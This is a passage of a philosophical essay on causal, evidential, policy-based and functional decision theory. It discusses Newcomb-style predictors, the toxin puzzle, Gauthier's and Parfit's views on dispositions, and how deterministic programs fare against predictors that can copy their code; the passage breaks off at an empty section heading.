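Someone who expects to choose badly in Room 2 has good reason to stay out, and Spencer exempts such people from the principle. A causalist can hardly claim this exemption, since he would be admitting that following CDT in Room 2 is choosing badly. Spencer thinks that Room 1 is the sensible choice for someone who knows he will follow CDT, and that the mistake is being such a person.

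### Present acts and future acts

Suppose the agent is sure that one box holds the whole $100, and thinks it equally likely to be A or B. If he could carry out a complete plan in a single act, CDT would value his plans like this:

- Enter Room 1: $35
- Enter Room 2 and take A: $50
- Enter Room 2 and take B: $50
- Enter Room 2 and take the envelope: $40

Every plan that starts with Room 2 beats Room 1, yet with a nearly perfect Frustrater he values entering Room 2 at almost nothing.

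The figures conflict because CDT treats a present act as an intervention and a future act as a fact to predict. When the agent considers taking A now, he holds the contents of the boxes fixed and ignores what his taking A would reveal about them. But he predicts his later choice, knowing that the box he takes is usually the empty one. The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale reasons the same way.

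Spencer had excused an agent who lost $15 on a pair of bets by arguing that the agent's earlier and later selves were in a prisoner's dilemma. That excuse does not apply to Two Rooms. Given the probabilities above, both selves rank every plan in Room 2 above Room 1, so conflict between them does not explain why the agent stays out of Room 2.

Predicting one's later acts can also help, as in a case Schwarz describes in *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*. The left door leads to $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and a psychologist has put $10 in whichever one she thinks the agent would take. An agent who is confident of going left does not know which box he would take, so he values each plan to go right and take a particular box at $5, and prefers to go left. But if he went right, he would almost certainly take the box with the $10. Going right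 is therefore worth about $10, which an agent who compares only complete plans misses. Schwarz suggests also allowing unspecific plans, such as going right without settling on a box.

### Valuing whole plans

Rothfus's *A plan-based causal decision theory* (2022) answers Spencer with a version of CDT that evaluates present and future acts in the same way. This version satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms, because at least one plan that ends with a box is always worth $50 or more, and an agent who ranks plans by value prefers Room 2.

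Spencer rejects this way out because he thinks there are no such options. Someone standing in front of the two doors can choose a door, but he cannot yet choose a box. Even if a causalist may rank plans that he cannot carry out in one act, he will rank highest the plan to enter Room 2 and take a box rather than the envelope. He then has the preference that the principle requires, but on Spencer's figures following the plan earns him $26 on average, less than the $35 an ordinary causalist would have had.

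Rothfus also concedes that treating present and future acts alike does not secure the principle in general. The principle can fail if a planner considers only plans that he expects to carry out. Suppose that Room 1 still pays $35, and that Room 2 contains a $40 envelope and a single box. A predictor who is right 90% of the time put $100 in the box if she expected him to enter Room 2, and otherwise left it empty. An agent who is sure that he will choose Room 1 thinks the box is only 10% likely to be full. He also knows that if he did enter Room 2, he would come to think the box 90% likely to be full and would take it instead of the envelope. By his present beliefs, entering and taking the box is worth $10, so he stays out and gets $35, although the envelope in Room 2 guarantees $40. Best-equilibrium CDT requires him to enter, because an agent who expects to enter also expects $90, whereas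 permissive CDT permits him to stay out.

An agent who could be relied on to take the envelope would have a reason to enter no matter what he believed. He would have to follow his plan even after coming to prefer the box.

### Policy-CDT and the peppermint

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modification of this kind, which they call policy-CDT. On Tuesday, the buyer follows the policy he would have committed to on Monday, even if he had no way to commit. He compares four policies: paying the seller $0.20, buying B1, buying B2 and buying nothing. Buying nothing is $0.20 better than paying, whatever the boxes contain, so he never pays, and the Dutch book fails.

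The buyer still loses money under policy-CDT. It tells him to buy a box, because he would have bound himself to do so if he had been given a free choice of contracts on Monday. He therefore loses $0.25 on average instead of $0.20 for certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that policy-CDT changes nothing in the simple sale, where the seller makes no Monday offer, because the buyer makes only one decision and has no earlier stage at which to choose a different policy.

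The buyer would do better to follow the policy he would have chosen before Sunday, when the seller made her forecast. But policy-CDT then needs a rule about how far back to go. One natural rule is to go back to just before the first decision in the problem, but Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which this has odd results. On Thursday, an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, a predictor scans his brain, and on Saturday he faces Newcomb's problem. If he could have committed on Thursday, CDT would have recommended committing to one box, because the commitment would have influenced the scan. So under policy-CDT he should take one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision is on Saturday, when the million is already there or not, so under policy-CDT he should take both boxes.

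The peppermint has no bearing on what is in the boxes or on what he wants, and he need not have expected to meet the predictor when he ate it. It matters only because it moves the start of the problem to before the scan. Everyone has made some trivial decision before any predictor examined them, so the advice depends on which earlier decisions one counts as part of the problem, and nothing in the agent's situation settles that. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, make a related point about sequences of choices in general. They see no essential reason to give an agent's initial attitudes priority over later ones, because removing the first stage of a problem makes the next stage the beginning.

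In a second example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the buyer's wife receives the seller's Monday offer instead of the buyer. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If that theory is ordinary CDT, she pays $0.20 to keep her husband away from the sale, so the couple lose the same amount he would have lost alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear what policy-CDT implies in this case, since the husband made no decision on Monday.

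### Plans from the beginning

Meacham proposes a rule that does not depend on where a problem starts. A comprehensive strategy specifies an act for every decision problem the agent could ever face. Let P₀ be the agent's initial probabilities and V₀ his initial values. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy S, summed over all the ways W the world might be, is:

- C(S) = Σ P₀(W, supposing S) × V₀(W)

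The agent should always perform the act that the highest-scoring strategy specifies. The rule has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how one reads "supposing S". In effect, the agent does what he would have bound himself to do at the outset. He can still act on what he has learned since, because a strategy can specify different acts for different states of information.

Meacham admits that it would be arbitrary to use the probabilities a person literally started life with. He prefers those the person ought to have with no evidence. Some readers objected that people should do what seems reasonable by their current beliefs, not their initial ones. Meacham answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way, these readers are assuming that the standard theory is right.

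The causal version gives the buyer much better advice than policy-CDT did. If the seller gathers her evidence during his lifetime, a strategy of refusing such boxes scores better than one of buying them, so he refuses both and loses nothing. But by the same reasoning he takes one box in Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor made her forecast before he was born. The causalist's results in the three problems depend on when his plan dates from:

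| | Two Rooms | The seller's two offers | Newcomb's problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No plan | Room 1, $35 | Pays on Monday, −$0.20 | Both boxes |
| Plan from after the forecast | Room 2 and a box, $26 on average | Buys a box, −$0.25 on average | Both boxes |
| Plan from before the predictor had any evidence | Room 2 and the envelope, $40 | Refuses everything, $0 | One box |

In none of the three rows does the agent avoid the losses and still take both boxes.

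Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends a related idea called resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out a plan because he adopted it, even when he would choose differently if he were starting afresh. McClennen therefore rejects what he calls separability, the condition that the right choice at any point depends only on what still lies ahead. Policy-CDT also violates separability, as the peppermint example shows.

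Unlike a resolute agent, someone who follows Meacham's rule needs no earlier plan and no special willpower. The two approaches also differ about Eve, who loses the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces of apple. Meacham's rule permits her to stop at some point, whereas resolute choice requires her to stop if she planned to. Resoluteness does not help an agent who starts with a bad plan. If the buyer used CDT's formula on Monday to choose a policy, he would resolve to buy a box and would carry out that plan on Tuesday.

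### When control is bad news

In Utility Cycle, an agent who could choose a whole plan would save the $60 he otherwise pays to switch boxes. But choosing a whole plan can also make an agent poorer, as Schwarz shows with a case adapted from Ahmed called Newcomb Insurance With A Coin.

At the first stage, the agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that he would take one box. He may take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor never errs about his choice, but she cannot foresee how the coin will land. At the second stage, before seeing inside the opaque box, he must bet on whether she correctly forecast how many boxes he took. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. His possible plans pay as follows, with averages where he tosses the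 coin:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

Suppose first that he decides one stage at a time. If he settles on one box, he is sure that the predictor foresaw it, and he expects to bet "right" and get $125. Taking both boxes and making the same bet would give him only $25, so his decision is stable. Settling on both boxes is also stable but pays only $25, so under best-equilibrium CDT he should take one box and then bet "right", which gets him $125.

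Suppose he chooses a whole plan at once. He cannot settle on the plan that pays $125. If he expected to follow it, he would be sure the opaque box was full, and taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would then pay $175. The plan to take both boxes and bet "wrong" is unstable too, because a predictor who foresaw it would have left the box empty. The only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". The box is then equally likely to be full or empty, so he averages ($125 + $25) / 2 = $75.

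Whatever the opaque box contains, the coin plan does at least as well as taking one box and betting "right". If the box is full, both plans average $125. If it is empty, the coin plan averages $25, while the other loses $75. But an agent who can control both choices at once is less likely to find the box full. Schwarz concludes that an agent who could bind his later choice at the first stage should not do so.

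This does not refute Spencer's claim that extra options are never unwelcome. Spencer compares decisions with the agent's beliefs held fixed, whereas in Schwarz's case the extra control changes what the agent should believe about the box. But it counts against policy-CDT. If the agent follows the plan he would have committed to just before the first stage, he gives up $50 on average. He avoids this only if he made his plan before the forecast. Committing then to take one box and bet "right" would have caused the predictor to fill the box, and he would get the full $125.

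Best-equilibrium CDT can also be dynamically inconsistent. It sometimes rejects the rest of a plan it allowed at the outset, even when the agent learns nothing between stages except what he has done. Schwarz proves that permissive CDT never does this under the same condition. Huttegger and Rothfus explain that dynamic inconsistency typically leads to a Dutch book, because someone who foresees that he will abandon a good plan may pay a fee to commit himself to it.

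In Spencer's counterexample, an agent may press two buttons, one after the other. If an unerring predictor forecast that he would press only the first, he gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for doing anything else. If she made any other forecast, he gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only ratifiable plan is to press both, for $10. But once he has pressed the first button, not pressing the second becomes ratifiable too, and is worth $12 to him if he expects to do it. Under best-equilibrium CDT, he should then drop his plan. This is awkward for defenders of CDT, because the requirement to pick the best equilibrium is what saved the player in Psycho Insurance from a certain loss.

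### Is the planner still a causalist?

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based theory that he regards as causal. He agrees with CDT that only causal dependence matters to a decision, but rejects its recommendation to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Under his theory, the agent sets aside some of what they have observed. Barnett argues that this apparent defect becomes a virtue when the agent needs to give reliable assurances, as Parfit's hitchhiker does.

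Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, draws the boundary elsewhere. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent who knew about the predictor in advance would bind himself to take one box. When the time came, he would blindly execute that earlier decision. He would still be a causalist, since CDT recommended the binding and he would have made no decision since. But an agent who deliberates on Saturday and chooses one box because that is what successful agents are disposed to do is following a different theory. Schwarz counts Meacham's rule among these non-standard theories.

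Schwarz's boundary seems better if CDT is a theory about which act to choose. Causalists defend taking both boxes by arguing that it pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. A planner who takes one box on Saturday must reject that argument, even if he used causal probabilities to select his plan. A planner who starts after the forecast can accept it and is clearly a causalist, but he keeps buying boxes from the seller.

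It is also not obvious that the best plan to start life with is to take one box. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon finds out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, then offers him a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque one. She has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both of the demon's boxes, but one-boxers in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. If the agent will face either the demon or the predictor, and neither ever errs, a lifelong plan to take one box in Newcomb's problem is better only if he thinks he is at least slightly more likely to face the predictor. A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity and reputation,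 so many everyday cases of trust may not be Newcomb problems.

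## The toxin puzzle: rational acts and rational dispositions

A plan made at the start of life influences a predictor only if the agent would carry it out. So the agent needs a disposition, a standing tendency to choose in a certain way, which others may detect and respond to before he chooses. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which having a disposition is worth $1 million but acting on it only does harm.

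A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day, with no lasting effects. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner you trust will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind after it has been paid.

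Forming this intention is harder than it looks. If you plan to form it and drop it after midnight, you do not intend to drink. The agreement forbids creating incentives to drink, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, and it also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the terms. So you can see tonight that tomorrow you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that you cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He thinks that intentions rest on reasons for acting, so people cannot intend whatever it would benefit them to intend, just as they cannot believe whatever they want.

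*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes conditions that make an intention impossible from conditions that only prevent someone from forming it rationally. If the obstacle to intending to drink the toxin is of the second kind, a hypnotist could still produce the intention.

The scanner need not be perfect. Wapner (2024) replaces it with a lie detector and reports that current lie detectors are about 70% to 80% accurate. At 75% accuracy, someone who sincerely says he will drink the toxin gets $750,000 on average, and someone who says so insincerely gets $250,000, so the intention is still worth $500,000.

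Suppose the illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000. Tomorrow afternoon, CDT values drinking the toxin at $10,000 less than not drinking it, whatever your bank balance. EDT does the same once you have checked the balance, because drinking then gives you no evidence about the money. As in Parfit's hitchhiker, both theories forbid the act that you would profit from being disposed to perform, and nobody exploits you.

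Asking which act is rational tomorrow is therefore different from asking which disposition is rational to acquire tonight. CDT recommends acquiring the disposition to drink if you can do so before midnight, since that would cause the billionaire to pay. After midnight, it recommends getting rid of that disposition. An agent's designer faces a third question, because he can act before any scanner does but has to choose one set of dispositions for every situation the agent will encounter.

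### Making oneself irrational

Parfit holds that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, even though what one then does is still irrational. In an example he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. On Parfit's view, the man was rational to take the drug, though what he does under its influence is irrational.

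Lewis's answer to the one-boxers fits this pattern. Becoming a one-boxer before the prediction may be rational, but refusing the extra $1,000 afterwards is still not rational.

On this view, people who always follow a theory that requires them to do what is best for themselves sometimes do badly, but that does not refute the theory. It also requires them to change their dispositions when that would help. The theory specifies which acts are rational, but does not imply that people would benefit from being disposed to perform only those acts.

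### Gauthier's case for drinking

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that drinking the toxin is rational. He begins with a story, adapted from Hume, about two farmers. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better by harvesting together. But I am about to retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, helping you would take work and gain me nothing. You can tell whether I am sincere. If I know that I will have no sufficient reason to help you, I cannot sincerely assure you that I will, and we each harvest alone.

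Gauthier thinks I have mistaken what my reasons are. My aim is for my life to go as well as possible, and a way of deliberating is rational if using it serves that aim best. In judging this, he counts the acts that a way of deliberating makes possible as well as the acts it selects. If I deliberate in a way that leads me to keep worthwhile assurances, I can give you a sincere one and get your help, so this way of deliberating is rational. He adds that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it, and concludes that I should help you even though I would be better off in Florida a week sooner.

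The same argument tells you to drink. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves you $990,000 better off than doing neither. Gauthier points out that you would happily spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth set to release the toxin in the morning, if that were the only way to convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink gets you the same money without a night strapped to the couch.

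Gauthier had defended a similar view before. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, describes Gauthier's theory of "constrained maximization", on which people should keep mutually beneficial agreements and otherwise do what is best for themselves. Gauthier argued that this theory is correct, not merely that people benefit from believing it.

Parfit's side can compare acts with beliefs. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that the Earth is flat, it might be rational to take a pill that made you believe it, but the belief would still be false. Gauthier replies that beliefs are judged by their truth, which does not depend on how anyone reasons, whereas acts have no such independent standard. He holds that only the agent's aim can make one way of deliberating better than another, and he sees no reason to prefer an account on which rational people must get around their own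 rationality.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether acts have an independent standard of rationality. A causalist thinks they do, and judges an act by how well things would go if the agent performed it. Gauthier's argument shows that a different standard is available and has an attractive feature, but it does not refute the causalist's standard.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that drinking the toxin isn't rational just because intending to drink it was. The intention is rational because it earns $1 million, but drinking earns nothing. If the earlier intention is supposed to count as a reason to drink because it served your overall interests, then those same interests are a reason not to drink when the time comes. Levy accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is better than doing neither, but he holds that a course of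 action can be worthwhile even if its last step is irrational.

Gauthier's view also faces a problem of timing. The best disposition before midnight is to drink the toxin, but the best one after midnight is not to. Even if the best disposition determines which acts are rational, Gauthier needs a reason to use the earlier one. Policy-CDT had the same trouble deciding how far back to go for its plan.

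### When a good disposition turns out badly

The standard objection to Gauthier uses dispositions that were worth acquiring but lead to disaster. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines that you and I are on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. You have a bomb and have made yourself someone who always carries out threats, so that you can enslave me. My only defence is to become someone who always ignores threats. I manage it, and you should now see that threatening me is pointless. But you make a mistake and threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If acting on a rational disposition is always rational, I should refuse, even though giving you the coconut would save my life.

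Gauthier had already retreated from a view that strong. In *Assure and Threaten*, he holds that it is rational to honour a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had made no commitment. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, since you end up $990,000 ahead, and so does paying the driver who rescued you from the desert. Carrying out a failed threat normally does not, because you made the threat to avoid a loss, have suffered the loss anyway, and would now add another. Gauthier therefore gave up his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He still allows some threats as part of a general policy that benefits you overall, but not one whose failure would require you to bring utter disaster on yourself.

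By this test I may hand over the coconut, assuming that a slave's life is better than death. But if I know in advance that I would hand it over, I cannot sincerely become a person who ignores threats, and you can go on enslaving me. So the revised theory avoids the disaster, but I lose the protection that being disposed to ignore threats would have given me.

Following Gauthier's test can also mean missing ordinary gains. In one of his examples, helping each other has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to me and a 20% chance of being worth 0, and I get 5 if neither of us helps. You will help only if I promise unconditionally to help you in return, and such a promise is worth 6.4 to me on average. But if I am unlucky, keeping the promise leaves me with 0 instead of 5, so by Gauthier's test I should break it. Because I know this in advance, I cannot sincerely make the promise, so you don't help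 and I get 5. If I expect to make many such promises, a policy of making them might solve the problem. Gauthier admits that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee that an agent's choices look best from every point in time.

### Choosing the output of a procedure

Some philosophers judge dispositions or decision procedures directly, as Justin Fisher does in his disposition-based decision theory. Preston Greene argues for "success-first" theories, which start from how well people do when they follow a theory across many kinds of problem, rather than from intuitions about particular choices.

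Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, has attracted more discussion. An agent who follows it treats his decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a predictor with an accurate model of him to two working calculators, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither influences the other. When the agent imagines taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, he also imagines that the predictor's model of him took both, so he takes one. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer contains no model of anybody, so he treats it as fixed and smokes if he enjoys smoking.

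They also apply FDT to blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless he pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay once the program is running, so she blackmails them. A follower of FDT refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, because if his decision function's output were "refuse", she would probably never have sent it.

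This protection depends on her predictions being extremely accurate. Suppose there is a probability e that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is below 0.1%. If she makes this mistake one time in a hundred, FDT recommends paying her.

In Adversarial Offer, FDT refuses to buy, as critics of CDT want, provided the seller predicts by modelling the buyer's reasoning. If the buyer's function outputs "buy B1", her model probably gave the same output and she left B1 empty, so buying it is worth −$0.25. Suppose instead that she predicts from a hidden feature of his brain that tips him towards one box when both look equally good. This feature seems more like the lesion than like a second calculator. If he therefore treats the contents as fixed, at least one box again looks worth $0.50 more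 than its price, and he buys at a loss, as a causalist would.

### Better by what measure?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz thinks these recommendations are insane. In his view, if paying $1 will save you from ruin and you will never face a similar choice again, you should pay, and it is irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

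Schwarz also doubts that followers of FDT do better. Of two people who have received the blackmail letter, the one who pays is better off. Followers of FDT do better only if one also counts the letters they never receive. Schwarz finds it reasonable to count these when they result from the agent's own dispositions, and compares this to asking what an engineer should build. But what the engineer should build then depends on the environment. If somebody were waiting to punish followers of FDT, the engineer should build an agent that doesn't follow FDT.

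Yudkowsky and Soares accept this last point, and claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how the agent decides. They admit that they have no formal test of fairness. For example, a game could punish anyone who acts as a particular follower of FDT would act. The game seems fair by this description, but that follower always loses it. Schwarz adds that a causalist will not accept Newcomb's problem as fair, which renews the old dispute about unequal opportunities. The causalist's reason is that the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control.

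People who follow FDT can do badly even when no one is trying to punish them for it. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So, according to FDT, he should have children. A causalist in his position would notice that he already exists, choose not to have children, and have a much better life.

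The theory also requires agents to suppose that a function has an output it does not have, which is mathematically impossible. Mathematicians suppose impossible things too, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do so to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so this kind of reasoning can't give an agent the definite probabilities it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main open problem for their theory is finding a method for working out what depends on a function's output.

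Schwarz would rather give a causalist different desires. Suppose two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causalist confesses. One who cares equally about both sentences compares totals:

| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay silent | 2 years | 10 years |
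| Confess | 10 years | 10 years |

Silence is now never worse and sometimes much better, so CDT recommends it. Likewise, a proud man who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causalist who cares about others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never arises.

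This is sensible advice for an engineer but less useful against the seller of boxes. A buyer would refuse her $3 prizes if his dislike of dealing with her were worth more than $2 to him, just as he would under a contract penalty of that size. If she is 99% accurate and offers $99 instead, he needs a dislike worth $98 to be sure of refusing. The example would also no longer apply to him, because it concerns an agent who cares only about money.

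### An early decision as a common cause

Spohn tries to show that CDT can recommend drinking the toxin and one-boxing. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but came to think that a theory must have a poor conception of rationality if its defenders complain that irrationality is rewarded. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), he argues that decision theorists have confused deciding with acting.

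If you decide about the toxin only when you are standing in front of it, your decision comes after the scan and you should not drink. But the offer was for a decision made before midnight. Such a decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking:

- Scanner's reading ← decision → drinking

CDT can evaluate the decision to drink by all its effects. In Spohn's version the prize is $10,000 and the illness lasts a few hours, so deciding to drink is clearly better. The next day you drink without thinking about it again. Spohn holds that having decided includes refusing to reconsider, and that someone who expects to make a second decision tomorrow has not yet decided.

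Spohn compares this to two stories about smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, avoiding cigarettes does not improve your health. If the desire causes cancer by some route other than smoking, you should try not to have the desire, and so not smoke. Spohn thinks the decision to take both boxes is like the harmful desire. He still recommends taking both boxes if an earlier factor produces both the prediction and the decision.

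This is a good account of what to decide about the toxin if you can decide once and for all. But nothing prevents you from reconsidering, and if you did, then according to CDT you should pour the toxin away. Kavka's difficulty was that a clear-headed person can foresee this.

Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn, because people in it usually learn the rules after the predictor has acted. He suggests that they may have been committed to taking one box all along, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. Deliberation would then reveal the decision instead of producing it. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The suggestion doesn't help an agent who finds no such commitment in himself.

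### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes asking, as a policymaker would, how well people would do on average if everyone in a population were made to follow a given theory.

For Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum and z the large one. The score of a theory is:

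- Score = x × P(agents take both boxes) + z × P(predictor forecasts one box)

Both probabilities are those that would result from imposing the theory. Let D be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT would raise the chance that the predictor forecasts two boxes. Under CDT people take both boxes and under EDT they take one, so CDT scores higher if D is less than x/z. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, that means less than 0.001. Two examples show how much depends on this number:

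| | CDT's score | EDT's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts ignore the theory and are evenly split | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Forecasts follow the theory with 99% accuracy | $11,000 | $990,000 |

A predictor who reads brains would notice that a government had taught everyone CDT, but one who goes only by age, sex and education would not. In the second row, EDT's advantage is $979,000, the same amount CDT would have the agent pay before the scan for a contract to take one box. These figures measure the causal effect of adopting a theory, not of choosing an act, so a causalist can accept them all and still take both boxes.

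The results assume that agents have accurate beliefs about the quantities their own theory uses, that the predictor treats theories alike if they always lead to the same act, and that each agent chooses once, independently of the others. Sjölander also proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT whenever agents' beliefs are accurate in this way and a theory affects people only through their acts. But a predictor who can detect which theory people follow violates the last condition, and the critics' cases depend on such predictors.

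A third theory, "personal decision theory", scores best under the same conditions. It recommends that each agent maximise his own result, whereas Sjölander defines CDT by average effects in the population. If smoking would benefit 60 people in 100 and harm the other 40 by the same amount, everyone would smoke under his CDT, but only the 60 would smoke under the personal theory. Sjölander suspects that some authors have always meant the personal theory by "CDT". The theory's perfect score requires each person to know exactly how each act would turn out for him, which in Newcomb's problem would include knowing what is in the box. The personal theory also recommends taking both boxes.

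### A disposition that helps only through its acts

By Sjölander's measure, imposing CDT on the seller's customers before she makes her forecasts costs them $0.25 each on average, if she is 75% accurate about which box they will buy. Imposing EDT costs them nothing. But if CDT were imposed after she had correctly forecast that they would all refuse to buy, both boxes would be full and each new causalist would gain $2.

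Parfit's distinction lets a causalist accept that the buyer loses $0.25 and still defend the purchase. He can say that buying a box on Tuesday has the best expected effects, given what the buyer believes about the boxes, but that it would have been better to be someone who refuses.

But the distinction works less well here than in the toxin puzzle. The intention to drink is valuable because the billionaire pays for it, whatever you do later. The man who takes Schelling's drug benefits because the robber sees that it has made him irrational. In both cases the benefit comes from something other than the irrational act. Nobody rewards the disposition to refuse the seller's boxes, since a refuser gets nothing from them however she fills them. When she makes no Monday offer, the disposition saves him money only by making him refuse. A causalist therefore has to say that the disposition is worth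 having solely because of the acts it produces, and that each of those acts is a mistake.

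## A program whose code others can read

A human buyer can hope that the seller of boxes will mispredict his choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a buyer has no such hope if it is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code. She can run the program on the offer she plans to make, see which box it buys, and leave that box empty. Her copy will give the same answer as the buyer, however cleverly the program reasons.

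The buyer's average loss of $0.25 then becomes a certain loss of $1, and the seller can make it much larger. The program gives at least one box a probability of one half or more of holding the prize, so CDT recommends buying whenever a box costs less than half the prize. If the seller puts $1,000,000 in every box she expects the program to leave, she can charge $499,000 for a box, and she keeps the prize because her predictions are never wrong. The more money a program has, the more it can lose to her.

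### Predicting people and predicting programs

Nobody could copy a human buyer as exactly as they could copy a program. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an atom-by-atom copy could in principle predict any agent that chooses deterministically. But Neal notes that quantum physics rules out copying a physical state perfectly, and thinks that a slightly inaccurate simulation of a person might choose differently from the original.

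His realistic predictor sorts people into categories instead. In an example with invented numbers, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box in Newcomb's problem, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor always forecasts one box for people in the smaller group, and forecasts one box 13.9% of the time for people in the larger group. She predicts correctly for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

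The only figure Neal gives from real choices comes from a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky. They told 40 people that a program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule using the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks the true accuracy was probably lower, because they tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to choose it. A seller who could predict purchases with 70% accuracy would make $0.10 a sale with a $3 prize.

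Programs are much easier to predict, because engineers design digital computers so that their state can be copied exactly from one machine to another. Neal observes that a predictor could run a copy of a participating program on a faster computer and have a perfect forecast before the original began to deliberate. This works only if both have identical artificial surroundings. A program that receives live video, for example, may act on something its copy never received.

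The duplicate cannot tell that it is a duplicate, which gives a causalist a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a program assigns a probability of 0.5 to being the duplicate, and its goal is for the original to have the money in either case. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. If it is the duplicate, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Under CDT, the expected value of taking one box is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 higher than that of taking both.

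Even with this reasoning, the program can still lose money to the seller of boxes. Suppose it is sure that it will refuse, and again gives itself an even chance of being her copy. If it is the original, both boxes are full and buying one would gain $2. If it is the copy, choosing a box would make her leave that box empty, but this would cost nothing because the original will refuse anyway. Buying is therefore worth $1 more than refusing, so refusal is still not ratifiable. If the program deliberates in Skyrms's way, it settles on a one-third chance for each box and for refusing, and loses $1 two times in three.

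### Randomness and concealment

A program can avoid perfect prediction by consulting something the seller cannot copy, such as a device that measures electrical noise. An ordinary software random number generator would not help, because it calculates its numbers from a starting number, which the seller can copy along with the rest of the program's state. Like the human buyer's coin, the noise device fails if the seller empties the boxes whenever she sees the program use it, and a seller who has read the code knows what to watch for.

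The program could also hide its code. Suppose the seller has only an old version, which picks the same box as the current one 60% of the time. She must then keep the prize below $2.50 to make a profit. If the prize is $2.40, the program still buys, and she earns $0.04 per sale on average. Hiding the code cuts the program's average loss from $1 to $0.04, but the loss disappears only if her accuracy falls to 50%.

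Hiding the code is a disadvantage when the other party wants reassurance. Parfit's hitchhiker would gladly let the driver read his mind if he were someone who would pay. A program can prove that it will repay a loan by showing the lender its code, but if it keeps the code secret, it has to convince the lender some other way. It could show the code only to people it trusts, but they might pass it on.

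### Contracts that others can read

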